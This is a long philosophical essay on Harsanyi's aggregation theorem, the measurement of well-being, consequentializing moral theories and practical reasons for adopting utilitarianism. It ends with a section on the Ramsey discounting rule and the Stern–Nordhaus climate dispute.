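With equal weights, the theorem ranks B above A. A utilitarian who measures well-being by w would choose A and regard the ranking that favours B as prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. But if √w is the true measure of well-being, that ranking is the utilitarian one.

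The theorem cannot show which of these sums is utilitarian, because w does not appear in it. It starts from rankings of prospects, which are the same whether we write them in terms of w or √w. Sen and Weymark thought Harsanyi needed a separate argument that utility measures well-being.

Harsanyi objected that Sen would have us maximise a sum of people's utilities while refusing to call the utilities a measure of their welfare. He called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

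He had a point, because the theorem is a problem for anyone who wants to keep adding up well-being, w. Suppose we can give two people 5 units each for certain, or toss a coin that gives them both 16 or both 0. If each person's utility is √w, the certain option is better for each of them, with a utility of about 2.24 against an expected 2 for the toss. But the toss has the higher expected total of well-being, 16 rather than 10, so a utilitarian who adds up w would choose it even though it is worse for both people.

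To avoid this, he could deny that caution about well-being is good for people. This requires what Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Bernoulli's Hypothesis, that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it gives her more well-being on average. Equal increases in well-being are then equal increases in utility, and the theorem supports the ordinary utilitarian sum. But the principle implies that 10 units of well-being for certain are no better for a person than a coin toss between 20 and 0, which is hard to believe.

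Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest defending risk neutrality indirectly. Given impartiality, they argue, the correct attitude to risk must be the same for everyone, and neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This is a weak reason, because a moderate degree of caution that was the same for everyone would also satisfy all the conditions, and symmetry by itself does not make a claim about people's good more likely to be true.

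Harsanyi's other argument for adding has the same gap. He imagined someone choosing which society to live in, with an equal chance of being anyone in the one she chooses. If she maximises her expected well-being, she chooses A over B, because average well-being is 8 in A and 6 in B, but if her utility is √w, she chooses B. Rawls, who used a similar thought experiment, concluded that people would give priority to the worst-off.

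A blog post called *Harsanyi's trick* makes the objection with an example about holidays. Suppose we care only about how far away a holiday is and how long it lasts, measure each from 0 to 1, and give a value of 1 to a holiday with the maximum of one and zero of the other. Suppose also that a travel agency sells lotteries between holidays, and that we define a lottery's distance and length as the averages over its possible trips. It then follows that the value of every holiday is its distance plus its length. That can't be right, because we could have measured distance on a different scale, such as the logarithm of kilometres.

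The error is treating a lottery between a long trip and no trip as equivalent to a medium-length trip. Nobody who values the second week less than the first should accept that. The comparison is a little unfair to Harsanyi, because the average length of a holiday lottery is only a quantity we defined, while we already understand the question of how good a gamble is for Ben. Still, the example shows why it is risky to read the sum's simple form as a discovery about value, since part of that simplicity comes from the scale.

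### Fixing a scale for well-being

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves (2017) defends Harsanyi by questioning whether w exists. She argues that before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another for the person living it, and could make some rough comparisons of how much better, but their use of the word "well-being" did not pick out one precise scale.

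One of her illustrations is a delivery of cubic packages. We can easily tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" might mean twice the width, twice the surface area or twice the volume. Until the speaker chooses one, nobody can say whether the bigger cube needs a door twice as wide. Similarly, Newton's followers used "mass" for what relativity theory later separated into two quantities, and modern textbooks pick one of them.

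According to Greaves, Harsanyi could likewise stipulate that well-being rises in step with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. This is allowed because it makes "well-being" more precise without changing the word's settled uses, whereas nobody could eradicate poverty by redefining the phrase to mean building a particle accelerator. If the theorem's conditions are correct, it then supports a weighted form of utilitarianism, though Greaves accepts that it does not show the weights are equal.

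Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already compared utility to temperature. Before people had thermometers, they could rank things from cold to hot, but any numbers in the right order would have represented that ranking equally well. With better methods of measurement, scientists narrowed the choice to scales that differ only in their zero and unit, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The comparison holds up fairly well at first, because both cases involve some choice. Physicists could have used a quantity S equal to the square root of the absolute temperature T. The ideal gas law would then be PV = NkS² instead of PV = NkT, and no experiment would refute it.

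But the case for T rests on much more than one tidy formula. Equal amounts of water at 20 °C and 60 °C mix to very close to 40 °C, and in a gas, equal steps in T match equal steps in the average energy of the molecules. These separate experiments support the same scale.

For well-being, we would need separate ways of measuring the size of a step. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several:

- We could ask how many years in one condition are worth one year in good health. This assumes that well-being adds up over time.
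- We could count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, as Edgeworth proposed.
- We could use something in the body that goes with pleasure, such as a hormone level or the firing rate of certain neurons.
- We could ask how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match a large benefit to one person. But this method adds up well-being across people, so it assumes what utilitarians are trying to establish.

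If the first three methods agreed with the scale from gambles, we would have some reason to think they all measured one quantity, but there is no particular reason to expect them to agree. Greaves points out that the number of distinguishable steps between two states may have little to do with how much the difference between them matters. She takes this as a reason to prefer the scale from gambles, which at least comes from judgments about what is good for people. That is a fair reason to choose the scale, but it doesn't establish the kind of agreement between methods that physicists found for temperature.

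Harsanyi's stipulation also doesn't change the ranking of A and B. If the cautious attitude to risk in the example is the right one, and the conditions hold, B is better than A whatever we call the numbers. The choice of scale only determines whether we describe that ranking as utilitarian. So Greaves may well be right that the dispute is about words, but if she is, utilitarianism is true partly because of how we decide to use "well-being".

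Broome goes further, holding that "Ethical judgements help to determine our metric of good", as the philosopher Jake Nebel quotes him in an online comment. On this view, the total of people's good equals the general good because of what the words mean, so nobody could discover that sum-ranking is false, and its truth would not be much of a discovery either. Nebel disagrees and prefers to think that we can compare people in some independent way.

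Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defended Harsanyi without changing the meaning of well-being. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of w, and assume that he can extend this ranking to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that he also ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if the possible outcomes are varied enough, the two sums produce the same ranking only when each person's utility rises linearly with w.

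In the square-root example, the sums rank A and B differently, so the authors' assumption excludes it. Anyone else who meets the conditions must therefore also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of w. The authors claim only to have answered Sen, not to have shown that utilitarianism is true, and they admit that the weights may be unequal.

Their argument is valid, but someone who is convinced that caution about well-being is good for people can reason in the opposite direction and conclude that a classical utilitarian cannot meet Harsanyi's conditions. Greaves objects instead that if "well-being" had no definite scale to begin with, then w is just a symbol, and proving things about it does not give it a meaning.

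### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the condition that the overall ranking must obey the axioms. Suppose Ana has one concert ticket, and Ben and Cleo would enjoy the concert equally. Giving the ticket to either of them has an overall utility of 1. Under the axioms, a coin toss between them has a utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, so it is no better than handing the ticket to Cleo. But many people think the toss is better, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

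Diamond rejected the independence axiom for overall rankings, though not for an individual's own choices. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Sen developed this criticism in 1970 and that Harsanyi responded in 1975. Fleurbaey and Mongin consider the objection weighty, but their own argument takes the conditions for granted and so does not answer it.

A utilitarian can say that a coin toss has good effects, such as preventing favouritism and resentment. That is often true, but Diamond's case is supposed to leave them out. He can instead say that "Cleo gets the ticket after a fair toss" and "Cleo gets the ticket because Ana picked her" are different outcomes, and that the first is better, perhaps because unfair treatment is bad for Ben even if he never minds it. This reply saves the axiom, but if we can describe the outcomes more finely whenever someone has a counterexample,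 the axiom no longer excludes anything.

Another, more practical objection is that Harsanyi's approach needs precise information about both welfare and probabilities, according to a summary of the paper *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*. In real life we often have no idea what the probabilities are. The paper offers its own result, which is meant to need less information.

### Rewriting other theories as rankings of outcomes

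Moral philosophers redescribe outcomes in a similar way when they "consequentialize" a theory, which means rewriting it so that it requires people to bring about the highest-ranked outcome. James Dreier's simple recipe, from 1993, is to take whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory and "build them into the consequences".

If a theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as a bad feature of the outcome. A penalty of three points is enough to make Ana help Ben move house. But a simple penalty does not always match what people think about promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses a case in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, but with a penalty of three points for every broken promise, he should break it.

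The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking, in which his own broken promises count for more. Suppose Abe's count for 10 points in his ranking and other people's count for 3:

| | Same penalty for all | Abe's own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Abe breaks his promise, Bert and Carl keep theirs | −3 | −10 |
| Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl break theirs | −6 | −6 |

On his own ranking, Abe does best by keeping his promise. Bert's ranking would instead put a penalty of 10 on Bert breaking his promise. For an absolute rule, we can make the penalty infinite. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* uses the example of a ban on lying, which becomes an instruction to each agent to assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

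There is also a general method that needs no points. We take the original theory, which could be the Ten Commandments, and rank the outcomes of the acts it permits above the outcomes of the acts it forbids. The new theory then gives the same verdicts, because we copied them into the ranking.

Dreier thinks that a theory and its rewritten version are two notations for one view, as 100 °C and 212 °F are the same temperature. If so, the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is not important. Douglas Portmore thinks the rewritten version can be an improvement. He finds it very plausible that what a person ought to do depends on which outcome she ought to prefer, and he uses consequentializing to keep that idea while avoiding the verdicts that make people reject utilitarianism.

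Dreier's comparison with temperature scales seems too strong, because two theories can agree on every verdict and still explain the verdicts differently. A deontologist says that Abe should keep his promise because he made it. In the rewritten version, he should keep it because he ought to prefer the outcome in which he does. Portmore needs this difference, since he thinks the second explanation is better. But when we have constructed the ranking from the verdicts, it is hard to see how the ranking could explain them.

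The method works for other theories too. The encyclopedia describes how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism by saying that people must always show proper respect for humanity, and adding that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximises happiness. If being able to rewrite deontology as consequentialism were evidence for consequentialism, being able to Kantianize utilitarianism would be equally good evidence for Kant's theory.

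### Theories that resist rewriting

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, identifies three kinds of theory that consequentialism cannot cover, even on a generous definition. He defines it as the view that the right acts are exactly those whose outcomes come highest in a single ranking of possible worlds. The ranking can be based on anything, and the value of a world need not be the sum of the values of its parts.

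Some theories give different aims to different people, as in Abe's case. Portmore and others handle these theories by giving each agent a separate ranking. Brown replies that this leaves no single thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximise.

Other theories allow moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. If a theory absolutely forbids violating rights, and every act available to someone violates a right, nothing she can do is permitted. But among any finite number of ranked outcomes, at least one ranks highest, so consequentialism always permits at least one act. Dreier responds that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway.

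The remaining kind is less obvious. Brown imagines a theory that permits any act producing at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available:

| Available totals | Minimum required | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

In the first situation 100 is permitted and 80 is not, so 100 must rank above 80. But 100 is also available in the second situation, so a fixed ranking cannot put 80 at the top there.

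A determined consequentializer could say that choosing 80 when 120 was available is a different outcome from choosing 80 when the best was 100. By describing outcomes that finely, she could probably accommodate Brown's theory too. Smart had warned against this kind of move decades earlier, writing that if "the state of having just kept a promise" counts as a consequence, then someone who keeps promises simply because they are promises counts as a utilitarian. In that case, a person who recommends utilitarianism would be saying nothing.

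### A format and a theory

The format of ranking outcomes and choosing the highest can represent many theories, including egoism, most forms of deontology and the Ten Commandments. Utilitarianism restricts what may go into the ranking, which gives it content that people can object to. Welfarism excludes Ana's promise except for its effects on people's lives, and sum-ranking excludes any special concern for the worst-off.

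Harsanyi's theorem is partly about format and partly about content. Once its conditions are in place, we can write the ranking as a sum of utilities, which is a fact about format. The content is in the conditions, especially the Pareto condition, which makes overall goodness depend only on what is good for individuals. Even this condition can become empty. *Harsanyi's trick* points out that the mathematics allows us to count a violation of someone's rights as bad for everybody. If we do that freely enough, almost any moral concern can enter the sum as somebody's loss.

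So being able to express moral verdicts as the maximisation of one quantity is no evidence for utilitarianism, because we can do the same with its rivals' verdicts. A utilitarian has to defend the restrictions. Harsanyi's theorem helps, because it shows that someone who accepts its conditions cannot also give special weight to the worst-off person's utility. But the conditions are themselves claims about what is good, and Harsanyi, who thought that ethics could prove only hypothetical imperatives, did not expect the theorem to persuade people who reject them.

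People can also use the format without thinking that it describes morality correctly. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who is not a consequentialist, rewrites his own theory as a ranking of outcomes so that he can use decision theory to work out what it requires when he does not know what his acts will lead to.

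## Practical reasons for adopting a single scale

Someone who treats utilitarianism as a chosen framework doesn't need evidence that it is true, but needs a reason to use it rather than another standard. In the reply that trivialknot quoted, the Barefoot Bum mentioned one such reason, that reductionism makes the theory easier to use. Like Carnap's reasons for adopting a framework, this one appeals to a purpose the user already has.

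Practical reasons for adopting utilitarianism can apply to some uses and not others. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Robert Goodin recommends the theory mainly as a guide for governments. He admits that being credible only in some limited area would be a serious and perhaps fatal flaw, because nothing in the theory restricts it to one part of life. That is a problem for anyone who thinks utilitarianism is true of all acts, but someone who has merely adopted it can use it for budgets and not for friendships.

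### An answer in every case

Mill complained that other moral systems have no common umpire to decide between conflicting rules. A utilitarian can always compare the total utility of each option.

Sen and Williams agree that this promise is a large part of the theory's appeal, but they doubt that a rational person needs a complete ranking. Suppose Ana again keeps separate accounts for well-being and kept promises, with (13, 1) for helping Ben and (15, 0) for going to Cleo. If she stays at home and helps nobody, Ben gets 2 and Cleo gets 4, for a result of (10, 0). Without a rate of exchange between the accounts, Ana can't rank the first two options, but each is better than staying at home on at least one account and worse on neither. She can rule out staying at home and pick either of the others. Sen and Williams compare this to the fable of Buridan's ass, which could not decide which of two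 haystacks was better and starved because it made the mistake of refusing both.

A utilitarian can reply that gaps in a ranking are dangerous when choices come one after another. Suppose Ana plans to go to Cleo, at (15, 0). She then switches to helping Ben, at (13, 1), which her ranking allows. Later she switches back, but she now reaches Cleo late, so the result is (14, 0). Her ranking allows this too, because (14, 0) is better than (13, 1) on the first number and worse on the second. She ends up with a plainly worse result than the (15, 0) she originally planned. She could avoid this by keeping her original plan in mind or by fixing a rate of exchange between the two numbers.

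But fixing a rate doesn't make her a utilitarian. If a kept promise is worth r points, helping Ben scores 13 + r and going to Cleo scores 15, so she should help Ben whenever r is more than 2. Utilitarians set r at zero, but the wish for an answer in every case is no reason to prefer zero to three, because any fixed rate gives her an answer.

Utilitarianism doesn't always give an answer either. Sen and Williams point out that it can rank all the options only if we can compare different people's gains and losses precisely enough. If Ana goes to Cleo, Ben loses 3 points and Cleo gains 5. If we know only that one of Cleo's points is worth between half and two of Ben's, her gain is worth between 2.5 and 10 of his points, so the total could go up or down.

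### Making trade-offs explicit

In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argues for explicit arithmetic because he thinks people's feelings about large numbers are too unreliable to guide their choices. In one study, people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. In another, people gave far more towards treatment for one sick child than for a group of eight, though the total sum needed was the same.

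Yudkowsky's main example is about giving to charity. Suppose someone can split $100 equally among five projects that each save 5,000 lives, or give it all to one project that saves 50,000. The five projects save 25,000 lives in total. If she thinks saving 50,000 people is better than saving 25,000, she has a reason to choose the single project, however she feels about each project separately.

Yudkowsky also thinks people trade lives against money while denying that they do. They say no amount of money is worth a human life, but they will drive an extra mile to save $10. When a hospital or government sets a price on a life, people can at least see it and argue about it.

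This is a good argument for writing the quantities down, but a single total can also hide a trade-off. Scores of 13 and 15 show which option Ana should choose, while the pairs (13, 1) and (15, 0) also show what she gives up. Sen and Williams make a similar point when they describe utilitarianism as limiting the information a moral judgment may use. If the purpose is to let other people check the decision, it may be better to publish both accounts along with the rate of exchange.

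### A standard for public officials

Critics call utilitarianism impersonal and coldly calculating. Goodin agrees that these traits are faults in a friend but thinks they are virtues in an official. We want a mother to feed her own children first, but we do not want a civil servant to favor her own when she distributes disaster relief. Officials should also be calculating, because it is irresponsible for them to act on impulse and ignore the consequences.

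Goodin also argues that officials can hardly avoid thinking in aggregates. A government considering compulsory seat belts knows that they will save many more people than they kill, but nobody can identify in advance the few who will die because a belt traps them in a burning car. The government has to make one rule for everyone and judge it by its overall effects.

General rules are useful because people can plan around them and learn to apply them without supervision. They also weaken some well-known objections to utilitarianism. A government that hanged innocent people whenever this would calm a mob could not keep the policy secret for long. Everyone would then worry about being next, and Goodin thinks this anxiety would outweigh the benefits.

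Governments can also spread a burden. If a relief programme costs £1 million and only 1,000 people are willing to pay, each must pay £1,000. A tax on a million people costs each of them £1. Utilitarianism can therefore require a conscientious person to give a great deal in a selfish society, but much less as a taxpayer.

Goodin suggests that officials compare basic interests, such as food and health, which are much the same for everybody. He expects even these comparisons to be rough, and he does not claim that officials can measure happiness precisely. When the calculations don't settle a policy, people can debate it and still use the theory to identify what sorts of consideration should count. In *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* (1998), Goodin extended the argument from officials to citizens and voters.

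Sen and Williams accept that governments need general, explicable rules more than individuals do. But they question whether a society should have a single supreme decision-maker, since power may be divided among many bodies with different aims. Goodin's argument also supports several standards besides utilitarianism. An official can be impartial, make general rules and consider their effects carefully, but still give extra weight to the worst off. She would need the same statistics as a utilitarian and could publish her rule just as easily.

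### A common currency between groups

In *Moral Tribes* (2013), the psychologist Joshua Greene recommends utilitarianism as a way to settle disputes between groups. He imagines several tribes moving onto the same new pasture. Within each tribe, a shared morality stops selfish individuals from harming the group. But the tribes have different moralities, so rules that seem like common sense to one tribe seem wrong to its neighbours. Greene thinks they need a "metamorality", a higher-level standard for deciding between moralities.

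The dispute over abortion shows why he does not think appeals to rights can settle disagreements of this kind. One side says that a fetus has a right to life, the other that a woman has a right to choose, and reason alone can't determine which right is stronger. But the two sides can discuss how each policy would affect people's lives.

Greene looks for values that nearly everyone shares by asking what people would choose in hypothetical cases. Nearly everyone would press a button to avoid breaking a kneecap next week, even if pressing it gave them a mosquito bite. He thinks most people would also accept the bite to spare a stranger the broken kneecap. He concludes that people care about happiness, including other people's, and will accept a small loss for a larger gain. People of every tribe can also understand impartiality, although nobody lives up to it completely. Combining concern for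 happiness with impartiality gives the instruction to maximise happiness impartially.

He does not claim that utilitarianism is the moral truth. He is agnostic about whether moral truth exists, because he thinks any claim to have access to it begs the question.

The buttons don't fully support Greene's argument because they only show what people prefer when everything else is equal, which is rarely the case in moral disputes. Ana might also press a button that made a stranger keep a promise, even if it had no effect on anyone's happiness. To get from these preferences to utilitarianism, we have to assume that happiness should take priority when it conflicts with other things people value. Greene can say that happiness underlies many of those other values and is more widely shared than they are. This makes happiness a sensible place to start negotiating, but a group that cares deeply about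 another value has not yet agreed to give that value up.

Kraaijeveld and Sauer (2018), in *Metamorality without Moral Truth*, examine this and several other objections. One is that groups could argue just as fiercely about what happiness is and which policies produce it. Kraaijeveld and Sauer concede this, but they think the groups would gain a common way to discuss their differences. They take most seriously the objection that Greene is inconsistent. He needs a metamorality because nobody has access to moral truth, yet he dismisses anti-utilitarian intuitions as unreliable because they respond to morally irrelevant factors. If there is no moral truth for these intuitions to get wrong, it is unclear what makes them unreliable.

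Greene has a partial answer, because he describes relevance in terms of what people accept on reflection. He notes that juries in death penalty cases often respond to the defendant's race, although the people he is addressing agree that race is irrelevant. He can therefore criticise such intuitions by the standards of the people who have them, but only when those people agree about what is irrelevant. If Ben has thought carefully and still believes that it matters whether someone uses another person merely as a means, Greene cannot call Ben's intuition unreliable on these grounds.

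### Whether desires and ideals belong on one scale

Sen and Williams accept that treating Ben's need for help and his ideal of friendship as preferences of different strengths may be a reasonable way to explain his behaviour. If we want to predict whether Ben will be angry on Sunday, we may need to know only how strongly he feels about each. They give two reasons why it may still be the wrong way to justify a decision or to deliberate about one:

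- Moral ideas such as rights apply to some of a person's interests and not to all of his desires. Ben may have a claim to Ana's help because she promised it, whereas he has no claim to her company just because he would like it.
- People stand in different relations to their own desires and ideals. Ben can easily give up wanting a coffee. To give up an ideal, he would have to question many of his other beliefs about how to live.

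Hare's theory offers a way to handle conflicting ideals when everyone thinks their own deserve special treatment. Cleo, for example, may believe that a good friend drops everything in an emergency. If Ana counts both this ideal and the one it conflicts with as desires, she can ask how much each person cares without having to decide which ideal is right.

But this is neutral only between people who are willing to treat their ideals as desires. Ben thinks Ana should keep her word, but not because he wants her to. If he decided the ideal was mistaken, he would no longer think she had any reason to act on it. The strength of his feeling measures how disappointed he will be if she breaks her word, not whether he is right.

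Hare also replies that people should not use the scale in ordinary life. They should follow simple principles learned in childhood, feel strongly about them, and assess them by utilitarian reasoning only when they have time to reflect. Sen and Williams ask whether anyone could keep the two kinds of thinking apart. If Ana regards her loyalty to Ben as a means of producing well-being, she may find it harder to be loyal when it requires a sacrifice. Whether this happens is partly an empirical question, and many people seem able to value a habit both for its effects and for its own sake.

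### Taylor on higher goods

In *The diversity of goods*, an essay in the Sen and Williams collection, the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that utilitarianism owes much of its appeal to a model of validation that took shape with modern science. Since the seventeenth century, natural scientists have tried to describe things without mentioning how people experience them. Happiness seemed to be something they could establish this way, unlike God's commands or the virtues, so utilitarians could hope to settle moral questions by counting.

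According to Taylor, this model leaves out the distinctions people draw between higher and lower ways of living. For example, some people admire integrity, while others admire the Christian love that moved Mother Teresa to comfort the dying in Calcutta. Nobody can criticise Ana for not pursuing an ordinary goal, such as becoming rich, if it doesn't interest her. But if she has no interest in integrity, people who value it will think something is wrong with her. Taylor concludes that a higher good is not just a larger amount of what lower goods provide.

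He compares utilitarians to a drunk who dropped his key in a dark corner but looks for it under a street lamp because the light is better there. They count happiness because people rarely dispute its value, and leave out goods whose value is harder to defend. He adds that utilitarians make the same kind of distinction themselves, since they admire people with the courage to face facts without comforting illusions.

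Utilitarians can reply that a theory with a questionable origin can still be useful, and that they admire clear thinking because it leads to better results. Yudkowsky goes further, suspecting that people call some values sacred partly to show that others can trust them, because anyone who names a price sounds ready to betray the cause. He also argues that a value with absolute priority would crowd out all the others. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots had to prevent harm to humans before they obeyed any other law. If they had followed that rule strictly, they would always have had some tiny risk of harm to attend to, and the other laws would never have affected what they did.

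That is a strong argument against absolute priority, but Taylor's position doesn't depend on absolute priority. He accepts that people have to fit several goods, including happiness, into one life and decide which comes first, but he denies that these goods have a common unit. Ana might help Ben this Saturday and break a promise to him next month when Cleo is seriously ill. Those choices show that she will sometimes trade loyalty against well-being, but not that she does so at a fixed rate. If an observer worked out a rate from her choices, it would describe decisions she had already made, so it could not have helped her make them.

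Taylor's criticism is strongest against utilitarians who think their theory is better founded than its rivals because it allows calculation. Someone who has chosen utilitarianism for practical reasons doesn't have to believe this, but she still runs the risk he describes. A transport department that counts journey times and accidents may overlook that residents also care about governing their own town, because its spreadsheet doesn't include that.

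### Williams on simplicity

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), asked why anyone should expect the truth about ethics to be simple. Philosophers often try to manage with one or two basic concepts, such as duty or a good state of affairs, but Williams suggested that we may need as many as we find we need. Physicists, unlike moral philosophers, can use measurements to find out when a theory is too simple.

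A utilitarian who takes the framework reading can agree with all of this. She doesn't claim that her standard describes a truth, so she can like a simple one for the same reason sports officials like a simple scoring table.

Yudkowsky defends simplicity only when we multiply by numbers of people and by probabilities. He allows that the value of a single thing may be very complicated, and he says that music is worth more than the pleasure it gives. But if one life has a certain value, three lives have three times that value, however hard it is to say what makes a life valuable. This answers Williams by dropping classical utilitarianism's claim that there is only one kind of value, while still adding value across people. Someone who worries about how benefits are distributed will still object to the addition.

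Even as a tool, utilitarianism can be too simple for its purpose. Sen and Williams say that most people have needed moral notions that utilitarianism "can neither accommodate nor explain". For example, if Ben wants to tell Ana that she has let him down, he can't do so by giving his Saturday a lower number.

### Whether a chosen standard is arbitrary

Suppose Ana goes to Cleo and explains to Ben that the total was 15 rather than 13. Ben says that he never agreed to judge friends by totals. An athlete who enters a decathlon accepts its scoring table, but Ben has made no such choice. Bentham called it despotism to impose one's own sentiments on others, and Ben could bring the same charge against a utilitarian who admits that she chose her principle.

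The complaint that Ana's choice is arbitrary is fairly easy to answer. A person may learn Spanish because her neighbours speak it, and that choice isn't arbitrary just because other people have no reason to make it. It is harder to explain why Ben should care about Ana's standard. If utilitarianism were a moral truth, he would have a reason to follow it whether or not he wanted to. But if it is a framework Ana has chosen, any reason she offers him has to start from something he already cares about.

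Smart appealed to benevolence, and Harsanyi wrote that our moral commitments to others rest on "a general goodwill and human sympathy". If Ben wishes Cleo well, her broken wrist gives him some reason to let Ana off her promise. But he may not have enough goodwill to treat Cleo's gain as full compensation for his own loss. Some people have no goodwill at all. Greene says that anyone who would not make even a small effort to spare a stranger serious suffering is not part of the conversation. He is open about not trying to persuade such people, but they still have to live under the policies that others choose.

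A utilitarian can also point to inconsistencies among someone's existing commitments. The donor who wants to save as many lives as possible but splits her money among the five smaller projects can see a reason to change her mind without accepting anyone else's principle. Similarly, if Ben dropped his plans with Ana last year to look after a sick friend, he can't easily insist that promises always come first.

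This kind of argument can persuade people who would reject utilitarianism if simply presented with it. But they can resolve an inconsistency in more than one way. Ben might decide that he was wrong last year, or that his friend's illness was much more serious than a broken wrist. Greene himself says that reasoning can make our moral beliefs more consistent but can't supply the premises. A deontologist who has carefully sorted out his exceptions may have no inconsistency to expose.

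### Judging a standard by its results

People can also criticise a standard by the results of using it, but someone has to decide which results are good. If adopting utilitarianism led to fewer wars and better hospitals, that would seem a good reason for anybody to adopt it. If we judge the results by total happiness, however, we have already assumed the utilitarian standard. A deontologist could judge by how many people keep their promises, and he would probably prefer his own theory.

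Greene runs into this problem when he considers judging moralities by how well they promote cooperation, which he thinks is what morality evolved to do. He objects that this relies on a hidden moral axiom that whatever best serves morality's evolved purpose is right. He also gives the example of the Borg, a collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs other species and turns them into perfectly cooperative drones. If cooperation were the ultimate good, a universe full of miserable Borg would be an excellent outcome. Greene concludes that cooperation matters because of the happiness it brings. That is reasonable to value, but he still relies on a standard, with happiness in place of cooperation.

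Judging a framework by its results presupposes a standard, but that standard need not be the whole of utilitarianism. Kraaijeveld and Sauer note that people can want to avoid pain and conflict without first deciding that these are morally bad. Two groups who agree on little else may both want to stop fighting over a pasture, and they can compare proposed rules by whether the fighting stops. This limited aim can rule out some standards, but it doesn't determine how to divide the grass once there is peace. A fixed boundary might keep the peace as well as a calculation of everyone's happiness would.

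We can also test a standard against its own aims without assuming that those aims are correct. Goodin thinks that someone who tried to calculate the best act in every private situation would have no time left to act. If so, using utilitarianism directly in private life would fail by utilitarian standards. In *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman goes further. He argues that, by some of Greene's own arguments, people's personal conduct can meet utilitarian standards only if they believe that certain moral intuitions are correct, and not merely useful. They could still use utilitarianism to settle disputes about institutions. On that view, Ana may do more good by believing that her promise to Ben matters in itself, even if she votes for whichever health policy produces the most well-being.

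## Aggregation in use: climate discounting and AI training

Cutting carbon emissions costs money now and mostly benefits people who will live decades or centuries from now. Economists who advise governments on how much to spend usually add up the well-being of everyone affected, so climate policy is one of the few areas where people apply sum-ranking with actual numbers. AI developers also combine many people's preferences into a single score when they train language models, whether or not they have a moral theory in mind.

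### The Ramsey rule

To compare a future harm with a present cost, economists shrink the harm by a discount rate. At a rate of r per year, $1,000 of harm in t years counts today as $1,000 ÷ (1 + r)^t. The usual formula for r goes back to a 1928 paper by the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, which is how much less we count well-being just because it comes later. If δ is 1%, happiness next year counts for about 1% less than the same happiness this year.
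- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.
- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

The formula follows from adding up well-being over time. If consumption grows at a rate of g a year, the well-being gained from an extra dollar falls at a rate of about ηg a year, because the person who gets it is richer. We then discount that well-being by a further δ a year simply because it comes later. When δ is zero, the rule is impartial about time and discounts future dollars only because they will probably go to richer people.

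### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for large and early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, another economist, favoured a slower start and replied in 2007 that the case for such early cuts depended on Stern's discount rate.

| | δ | η | g | r | $1,000 of harm in 100 years counts today as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
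| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $5 |

Spending $100 now to prevent that harm would be worthwhile on Stern's figures but not on Nordhaus's. When Nordhaus used Stern's discounting in his own climate model, the recommended carbon price rose about tenfold.

All three inputs contribute to the gap. If we start with Stern's figures and change only δ to Nordhaus's value, the $249 falls to $63. Changing only η brings it to $70, and changing only g brings it to $125.

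Of the three, only growth is plainly a matter of fact. Economists can measure past growth, and their forecasts can turn out wrong. η is partly factual, since psychologists can study how much happier people become as their incomes rise. But a planner might also choose a high η to favour the poor, and both reasons enter the formula as the same number. The square-root example about Harsanyi's theorem has the same ambiguity. For δ, we can observe how impatient people are, but we can't infer from that how impatient a government should be on behalf of people who don't exist yet.

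Kenneth Arrow and several other economists described the two approaches in a 1996 report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The prescriptive approach starts from ethics and asks how we should value the well-being of future people. The descriptive approach starts from the choices people actually make when they save and invest. ("Descriptive" has a different meaning here than in the descriptive reading of utilitarianism. An economist who takes this approach describes markets, not moral facts.)

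Stern took the prescriptive approach. He thought the only good reason to give less weight to future people's well-being was that they might never exist. A δ of 0.1% allows for roughly a 10% chance that humanity dies out within a century. Ramsey had already called discounting for time alone "ethically indefensible", and Sidgwick held a similar view.

Nordhaus took the descriptive approach, choosing δ and η so that r matched the return on capital, which he put at about 5.5%. One advantage is that this accounts for what else we could do with the money. If we invested $100 at 5.5% instead of spending it to prevent the harm, it would grow to about $21,000 in a century, far more than the $1,000 that future people would lose. Nordhaus also objected to a planner imposing his own ethics on the world, and suggested that Stern was "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

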